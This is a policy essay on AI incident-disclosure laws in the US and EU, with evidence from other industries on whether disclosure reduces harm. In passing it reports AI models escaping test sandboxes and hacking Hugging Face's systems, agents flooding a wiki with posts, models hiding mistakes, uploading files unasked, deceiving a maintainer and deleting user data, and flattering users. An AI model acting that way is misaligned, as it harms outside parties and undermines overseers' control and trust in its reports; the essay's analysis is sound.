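The American laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and thresholds in the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically. The wording of the original, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), therefore matters well beyond California.

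SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. If ChatGPT misplaced a decimal point in drug doses and 1,000 children died in one night, the deaths probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident, because bad dosing advice meets none of these conditions.

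The law encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold, but doesn't require it. Suppose a company loses control of two models, one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the other with 0.9 × 10^26, and each injures someone. The company must report the first injury within 15 days but doesn't have to report the second. The encouragement doesn't extend to companies that have only ever trained weaker models, because the clause addresses frontier developers.

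The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, though it acknowledged in its findings that their models may one day be dangerous enough to need another law. Avoiding that burden is a fair reason to excuse a start-up from writing a long safety framework, but a poor reason to excuse it from reporting an injury, because the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

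The two states' deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours can start, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalties IRMI describes apply only to large developers. New York's Act does not give an injured family the right to sue.

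Little of this information reaches the public. The reporting section of California's statute, reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals. New York's first such report is due in 2028. Because so few companies train frontier models, the totals might still show whether incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital choosing a chatbot won't learn whose model failed. Members of the public can also submit reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and these are confidential too.

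Rules that require developers to publish safety frameworks let people read how a developer thought its model might fail, but usually not how it did fail. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework and, no later than a new model's release, summaries of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes published frameworks as the emerging consensus among state and international rules.

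Two think tanks have defended the approach. In *Regulating the Frontier*, an October report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that acting too early could entrench bad policies while waiting could leave people exposed, so SB 53 sensibly aims to produce evidence first. They add that California still has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

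Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require that someone has already died or been injured, or that a catastrophe has happened. A law meant to produce evidence should also collect near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended widening California's incident reporting and letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of this is law yet, and the legislature doesn't return until December 7 (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also define four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which don't require any harm to have occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Congress hasn't passed it or any of the rival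 bills that Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* surveyed in November.

### Europe and its postponed rules

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, so it covers more models. The EU also defines a serious incident mostly by what happened to people, regardless of how the model caused it. If a child ended up in intensive care because ChatGPT recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, OpenAI would probably have to report it.

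The AI Act only requires developers to report without undue delay. The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The AI Office and national authorities would hear about sick children only if someone had traced their illness to the chatbot.

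The Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. These apply to any AI system used in this way, however little computing power went into it, though Robodebt's averaging might not count as AI. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for these uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Developers' duty to report serious incidents in high-risk uses depends on the same classification, so in practice it will presumably be delayed too. Until the rules take effect, disclosure in Europe depends more on a model's power than the Act's drafters intended.

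### Model, use or company

Lawmakers can base disclosure duties on the model, its use, or the company that builds it. SB 53 starts with the model, using training compute, which developers can calculate in advance, as a crude measure of power.

Most other American AI law regulates particular uses of AI. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes state rules on companion chatbots, mental health applications, and "consequential decisions" about people. In Utah, for instance, a doctor has to tell patients at the start of an interaction that they are dealing with generative AI. Such a rule doesn't require the doctor to tell patients when the AI has been wrong. The federal order on self-driving cars is unusual in requiring reports of crashes.

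Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to do it alone. The dosing chatbot example supports this. A hospital may well be the first to find a fault, because its pharmacists check some of the answers, but SB 53 imposes no duties on the hospital. The law also seems to exempt a medical software firm that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used the required amount of computing power itself. The firm would then have no duty to report an error caused by its extra training, even though it would know the most about it.

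In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by Carnegie in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should start with the company. They argued that thresholds for single models soon go out of date, and that rules about use burden many ordinary businesses while missing what happens before release. The dangers that concerned them often come from a developer's activities as a whole, such as how it guards its model weights and uses its models internally. They suggested a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research, which would subject a few very large developers to oversight of the whole organisation, much as bank supervisors oversee a bank rather than just its loans. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such a rule would cover.

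A trigger based on company size would require the developer to report both injuries, which would remove the odd result with the two models on either side of 10^26 operations. It would also cover a model that is never released. But it needs a good measure of size. SB 53's extra duties depend on revenue, and a company can be important without selling much. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a developer worth $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. If such a company trained a frontier model before it had a product, it would have to report critical safety incidents but might not have to publish a safety framework.

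California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer."

None of these triggers determines which errors a developer has to report. A company-based law with SB 53's list of incidents would still not require developers to report the wrong doses.

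### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. The events of the following months mostly fell outside the categories in those rules.

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and entered systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the disclosures went as follows:

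- On July 16, Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion.
- On July 19, an OpenAI security alert led staff to investigate, and the next day they connected their own models to the Hugging Face incident.
- On July 21, OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement.
- On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own investigation on the same day.

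OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the intrusion within about a day of learning of it, sooner than the ordinary state deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days. But an OpenAI team had noticed some related conduct in late May, and the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know what it meant. If New York's law had been in force, lawyers could have argued about when OpenAI had enough facts for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred.

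It is also debatable whether the law applied. Nobody was killed or injured, so only SB 53's fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, comes close. That kind excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. The test the models were in was designed to measure their hacking skills, not to see whether they would deceive OpenAI. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting the incident, though a company could argue that it didn't have to.

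LaRoche (2026) also points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer has to keep. Fifteen states had to demand that OpenAI preserve its evidence about the intrusion, The Next Web reported. California's attorney general has since sued the company over the intrusion, according to Wiblin.

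The second episode became public on September 4, when outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while dealing with Hugging Face.

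In its defence, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning conduct its developers didn't want, similar to examples it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion was a security incident with an outside victim. It added that neither it nor anyone else had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which sets reporting deadlines, but accepts that thousands of odd posts on a dormant wiki don't fit any of the code's categories cleanly. The American laws have the same gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events."

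On September 16, OpenAI announced a disclosure framework and published six more cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then sort it into one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, typically those involving other companies, take longer and have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

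The framework doesn't seem to make harm a condition for disclosure. OpenAI says it favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and the six cases include models that concealed mistakes or uploaded files without asking, with no reported injury. This scope is wider than that of any of the laws. It makes sense for conduct that looks deliberate, because a model that hides a harmless mistake in a test may later hide a harmful one.

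The framework has the weaknesses of any voluntary promise. OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and an employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal only to the company's senior leadership. The earliest of the six cases dated from the previous October, so the public waited about 11 months to learn of it. The framework also covers misbehaviour but not ordinary error. OpenAI would publish a case in which a model invented a dose and hid this, but a case in which a model gave the same dose because of a misprint seems to fall outside the framework.

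### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic uses its system cards to report much of what it finds, and sometimes publishes a separate account of a single incident. In October 2026 it published an assessment of a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute published its own investigation, so readers could compare the two accounts, as they could with those from OpenAI and METR.

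Anthropic has also disclosed some more ordinary faults. In September 2025, it explained how three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. At its worst, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. No law required this disclosure, and the bugs were not catastrophic, but the explanation confirmed the decline for users who had wondered whether they were imagining it.

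Google DeepMind relies mainly on model cards and its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the framework, the company aims to tell governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk to the public that the company hasn't dealt with. This is closer to confidential reporting than to public disclosure, and it concerns what a model could do more than what it has done. Google has also been slow to publish documents about its models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card until April. SB 53 now requires developers to publish equivalent information about a frontier model by the day they release it.

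The three companies can't be fairly ranked by the number of incidents they publish. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. A company with six published cases might have worse models than a company with none, or it might have looked harder for incidents.

### Outside auditors and European investigations

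Auditors could help with this problem by checking what companies leave out. Illinois requires an audit every year. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation. These audits give the public some assurance that a company keeps its promises, but a company can pass easily if its framework promises little.

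The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a set of commitments at the White House. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, dismisses them as self-regulation. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know all the standards. As reported, neither deadline requires anyone to publish errors or the auditors' findings.

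The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption leaves the Commission no authority over such tests. If they are right, the EU has no power over a model during testing, when its developer knows least about it, even if the model has already hacked someone else's computers.

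### Errors that no rule covers

The widest gap in disclosure is for errors that do little harm to each user but a lot in total. Suppose one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users loses ten minutes a week to a wrong answer. That adds up to 200,000 hours a week, the working time of 5,000 full-time employees. No rule in the table requires OpenAI to count these errors or disclose them. SB 53 covers catastrophe, injury or deception, and the EU rules cover serious harm, so neither covers an error that never seriously harms any one person, however many people it affects.

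Developers sometimes admit errors like this. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days and later explained what had gone wrong, admitting that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. OpenAI could have kept this to itself, but it had more reason to explain because users were already posting examples, and a subtler fault would have drawn fewer complaints.

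The rules are harder to apply to lost data. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers reports that a GPT-5.6 model deleted users' files and entire databases, and classifies them as an incident with significant harm. In California, property loss alone counts only if it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. In Europe, the loss of a company's main database might count as serious harm to property, but the loss of a student's essay presumably wouldn't. A developer could therefore have to report one deletion but not thousands of others with the same cause. Whether regulators learn of a recurring fault may depend on whether they count it as one incident or many.

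Reporting every small error separately would be no improvement. The misplaced decimal point alone would produce 146,000 reports a year, and officials would learn little from any after the first. Regular figures on errors and usage would be shorter and far more useful, as would a single notice whenever a developer finds a fault that has affected thousands of answers.

The state laws also wouldn't cover another program like Robodebt. Canada's impact assessments wouldn't reveal such a program's errors either, since departments publish the assessments before they use the program.

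None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to tell people that an answer they received was wrong. If a child became seriously ill, OpenAI could report it to the AI Office on time and fix the decimal point the same day, while other parents who had written down the wrong dose kept using it.

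## Whether disclosure reduces harm

Telling a parent that they have written down the wrong dose obviously makes harm less likely. It is much less obvious that companies make fewer errors when they have to publish them. Nobody has tested this on AI developers with a good comparison group, so most of the evidence comes from mining, data breaches, heart surgery and aviation. Some of it is encouraging, but in at least one case publishing results seems to have left sick people worse off.

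### Safety records in front of investors

The best evidence of a benefit comes from American mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law changed only where people would see them.

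*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. At the covered mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and serious injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. The covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so this means roughly one fewer injury a year for every 530 workers. But coal output per hour of work also fell, by about 7%. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* summarises a later version of the study, which also found fewer citations, fewer injuries and lower productivity.

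The main weakness is that the disaster itself may have frightened listed companies more than private owners. Christensen and colleagues checked for this by comparing how the two groups responded to a 2006 law, which followed another mining disaster and applied to every mine, and found no difference. Inspectors might also have gone easier on mines whose citations would appear in financial reports, but minor citations, which companies didn't have to include, fell too. These checks don't rule out other explanations, but they make the result fairly convincing.

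Investors seem to have noticed the reports. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved when an inspector found an imminent danger at a company's mine. After the rule, they fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days. Senior managers also had to sign off on the figures, which may have drawn their attention to them.

### Telling victims, regulators or everyone

Disclosure can also help by letting victims protect themselves. Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data had been exposed, so that they could, for example, freeze their credit. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that didn't yet.

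Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared US states with and without these laws from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The estimate relies on victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and many victims never complain or don't know how the thief got their details. The comparison may understate the benefit, because a national company that tightens its security to comply with California's law also protects its customers in Alabama, which had no such law at the time. This shrinks the measured difference between the two states.

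Romanosky and colleagues avoided measuring the number of breaches because a disclosure law makes companies reveal breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet. The count can therefore rise while security improves. Other studies have used the count anyway, with contradictory results. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no reduction, while Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found a significant one. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem, since AI will probably look more dangerous in the first year of a new reporting duty.

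The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compares each state with a weighted mix of other states and estimates the effect of each provision separately. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Requiring them to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk raised reports by about 5%. This odd result may only mean that extra notices made people more likely to report a theft, although Kesari doubts this. The data cover only about 20 years, and some states had no close match.

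The 10% figure is better evidence for giving someone the power to investigate than for confidential reports to an authority, because some state attorneys general publish the notices they receive and the companies had to tell the victims anyway. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) similarly suggests that companies may need oversight before they comply.

Supporters of these laws also expected customers to punish careless companies, but there is less sign of that. In 2014 the American hardware chain Home Depot disclosed that thieves had stolen 56 million card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 of its stores that had a rival within three miles with 114 that didn't. If the breach had driven customers away, the stores near a rival should have lost more business, but Hydari and colleagues found no difference.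 Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%, though their estimate for customer visits rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The study also covers only one company over 20 weeks. Still, an AI developer may not lose many users over an error that affected someone else.

### Improving the figure or improving the service

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the effect of public disclosure on AI companies. It repeated a 2018 audit called Gender Shades, which had reported how often software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged a person's gender from a photograph. In the first audit, the three companies' programs misjudged the gender of 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and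 Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

These are large improvements, and the timing suggests that the audit helped. But the first audit named only three companies and didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so those two may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed and could have worked on that test in particular. A better score on it doesn't show that the software harmed fewer people.

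Death rates after heart surgery are the classic example of published figures that misled people. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing them for coronary bypass operations, both by hospital and by individual surgeon. New York's rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by about 41% between 1989 and 1992. This looked like a great success, but surgeons could choose whom to operate on, and they probably knew more about each patient's chances than the adjustment captured.

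David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). Because surgeons can turn down patients but can't choose who has a heart attack, they followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states. After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, sicker patients' outcomes worsened, and treatment cost more. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm on balance, at least in the short run. They studied report cards in only two states and only for the first few years, and surgeons may have adapted later.

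An AI developer could do the same thing by making its system refuse hard questions. If parents ask 900 easy questions about doses, of which the system gets 1% wrong, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 10% wrong, it makes 19 errors in 1,000 answers, or 1.9%. If it refuses all the hard questions, it makes nine errors in 900 answers, or 1%. The published error rate nearly halves although no answer has improved, and the parents of the most complicated patients have to look elsewhere. The remedy is to follow everyone who needed help, as Dranove and colleagues did, and not just those who got it.

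Publicity can also influence evaluators. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of restaurants by Jin and Leslie, in which hygiene inspectors became more likely to give scores just above a grade boundary once they knew that customers would see the grades. An auditor paid by an AI developer may be similarly tempted to raise scores.

### Confidentiality and limited immunity

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

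The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove identifying details, publish many of the reports in a database and send out warnings about urgent hazards. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

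Aviation publishes the lesson without naming the pilot. This is a more useful model for AI than complete confidentiality, which would have left TWA's pilots no better informed.

There is little direct proof that the system prevents crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and training have improved too, and every American pilot got access to the system at once, so there is no comparison group. There is better evidence that protection makes people report mistakes. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required aviation staff to report mistakes, kept the reports confidential and protected most reporters from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Much of this rise came from kinds of event that they hadn't reported before, but reports of aircraft flying too close together also rose,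 from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers were probably reporting more of these incidents, since the actual number is unlikely to have tripled.

According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially share reports of model tampering, voice cloning and other malicious acts. Companies can admit an attack more easily than a mistake because they are partly victims of the attack.

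In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes, apologising, and offering compensation when the care had been poor. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Their study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years. Their 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals did include comparison hospitals. It found less consistent benefits, but disclosure didn't increase the hospitals' costs. Because both studies measured claims and costs more than injuries, they are good evidence that hospitals can afford to disclose errors, but they don't show that disclosure made patients safer.

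An apology alone may work less well. Many states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in 2019 that these laws made doctors who don't perform surgery more likely to face a lawsuit. They suggest that an apology can alert patients to an error they would never have noticed. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because most parents who get a wrong dose from one don't know it is wrong, and a developer that tells them risks lawsuits it would otherwise have avoided.

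### How harsh penalties discourage candour

A little algebra shows how large that expense can be. Let F be the penalty a company pays for an error that it reports. If it hides the error, it pays nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability q. It then pays F plus an extra penalty S for hiding it. On money alone, reporting is cheaper only if

F < q(F + S)

or, rearranged,

S > F(1 − q)/q

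If the penalty for an error is £1 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a company can expect to pay less by disclosing the error only if the extra penalty for hiding it exceeds £9 million. If a legislature doubles the penalty for errors because it wants powerful companies to face harsher judgement, it has to double the penalty for hiding them too, to £18 million, or companies will have a financial reason to stay silent.

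Raising the chance of discovery lowers the extra penalty needed. At 50%, the extra penalty only has to exceed the original one, which is £1 million in the example. Preserved records, protected whistleblowers and access for outside researchers all raise that chance without making honest companies pay more.

Aviation encourages reporting mostly by bringing the penalty close to zero for an honest mistake that someone reports promptly. Pilots still have a strong reason to be careful, because they are on the plane. An AI developer's staff don't take the medicine their system recommends, so waiving every consequence would be riskier. A regulator could waive or reduce its own fine without reducing the compensation the developer owes its victims. Owing compensation would still discourage reporting, but a family whose child is in hospital shouldn't lose that money so that the regulator can get information.

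The formula also applies only if the company already knows about the error. Harsh penalties can discourage it from looking, since a company that never tests for misplaced decimal points won't know of any to report or hide. Leniency for reported errors therefore makes sense only if companies also have a duty to search for them.

### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. Its software then misread the collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The software's part could be seen as an innocent mistake, since a human driver started the accident and few engineers would have planned for this sequence.

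Cruise's account of the crash was harder to excuse. Its first written reports to NHTSA, required by the federal crash-reporting order, didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection apparently interrupted it, and nobody told them what the missing part showed. A law firm hired by Cruise later blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but didn't find a plan to deceive them.

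Authorities treated Cruise's failure to disclose as a wrong separate from the crash. When California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, it said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later faced about $2.1 million in penalties for what it told officials: $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete reports, $112,500 to a state regulator for withholding information, and a $500,000 criminal fine after it admitted filing a false report.

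The fines were small next to the other consequences. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, lost its chief executive and dismissed several other leaders. General Motors recorded a $478 million restructuring charge and stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Since California also thought the cars were unsafe, an honest report might not have saved the permits, but it would have spared Cruise the fines for misreporting and probably some of the distrust.

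### What companies tell investors about AI errors

Cruise is also unusual because the filings of its parent company, General Motors, mention the affair. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, linked 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, and searched each company's main SEC filings for the year after the incident. The filings identified only four of the incidents, or 1.3%. Two involved General Motors, and another was the failure of a home-buying business that the property website Zillow ran with an algorithm. The failure led to a charge of about $304 million. In three more cases the filings mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation.

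For 278 of the others, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and that language matched both in just 84 cases. The filings described none of the 57 errors by generative AI as a specific event. Chincholikar and Chawla don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, because companies have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important. They also didn't search press releases or company blogs, where some developers explain their errors.

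In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked an easier question of a larger sample. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to companies with SEC filings both before and after the incident. They then checked whether the company had ever disclosed that type of risk, even if it never mentioned the incident, and found that in half the cases it hadn't. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

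Coverage is improving, at least nominally. The share of incidents whose risk type was missing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, although many of the mentions were generic. If Google's chatbot gave out wrong doses, one sentence warning that its AI may produce inaccurate output could count as coverage, even though a hospital would learn nothing about the doses from it.

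Allmendinger and colleagues used language models for most of the classification, and people checked samples. A more serious limit is that the matched sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

The mine study could measure the effect of disclosure because the law required filings to include real citations. Companies report too few real AI errors in their filings for a similar test. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the changes that companies did make after incidents, such as Cruise's recall, to regulators, courts or the press rather than to the filings.

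### From thousands of mines to a few developers

The finding that warnings help people protect themselves carries over best to AI, because it doesn't depend on the number of companies or their motives. A parent can throw away a wrong dose as easily as a bank customer can cancel a card, if the warning arrives in time and isn't buried among dozens of trivial ones.

It is harder to say whether publicity would make developers more careful. The mines had common safety rules, and inspectors visited them several times a year, so investors could compare owners. AI developers have no common standard, so publicity may shame the company that is most open about its errors, even if others are more careless.

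The aviation evidence is about individuals who feared losing their licences. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably an engineer who notices a fault and fears losing their job, so protection for employees may transfer to AI better than immunity for companies. Airlines also gain when a rival avoids a crash, because crashes frighten passengers away from flying. AI developers share some of this interest, since one system's misconduct can damage the reputation of others, but they compete hard and have more secrets to guard.

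The small number of developers also makes any effect difficult to measure. If chance were the only other influence, a regulator would need almost 900 errors in the period before a new rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% fall afterwards. At 400 wrong doses a day, ChatGPT would reach that number in just over two days, if anyone could count them. Escapes from laboratories will hopefully never be common enough to measure this way, so for the worst failures the case for disclosure will have to rest on reasoning and analogy.

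Developers also release new models every few months, and each release changes the error rate for reasons unrelated to disclosure. Comparing states, as the breach studies did, won't help much, because people in Nevada use the same ChatGPT as people in California. That makes it hard to learn anything from when the state reporting laws took effect.

To get better evidence, outsiders could put a large set of questions, kept secret from developers, to every model before and after a disclosure rule takes effect. They should count refusals as well as errors, so that a developer can't improve its score by making its model refuse hard questions. Records of real injuries should come from sources other than the developers. Poison centres, for example, already record dosing mistakes and could ask callers whether the dose came from a chatbot.

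A common definition of AI incidents would help too. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for the SEC to define which incidents matter to investors. Its examples include errors that a company must remedy for many customers. If such a rule applied only to listed companies, private developers could serve as a comparison group, as private mines did. But each group would contain only a handful of companies, and they differ in much more than ownership.

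Comparing faults would be more promising than comparing companies. A regulator could gather a few hundred minor faults and choose at random which to publish immediately and which to share only with the developer for three months. Outsiders could then test whether other developers fixed the published faults sooner than the withheld ones. This would be wrong for a fault like the tenfold dose, because the experiment would leave some parents without a warning. For serious faults, everyone affected should get a warning, and researchers could vary the wording to find out which version gets people to check the dose.
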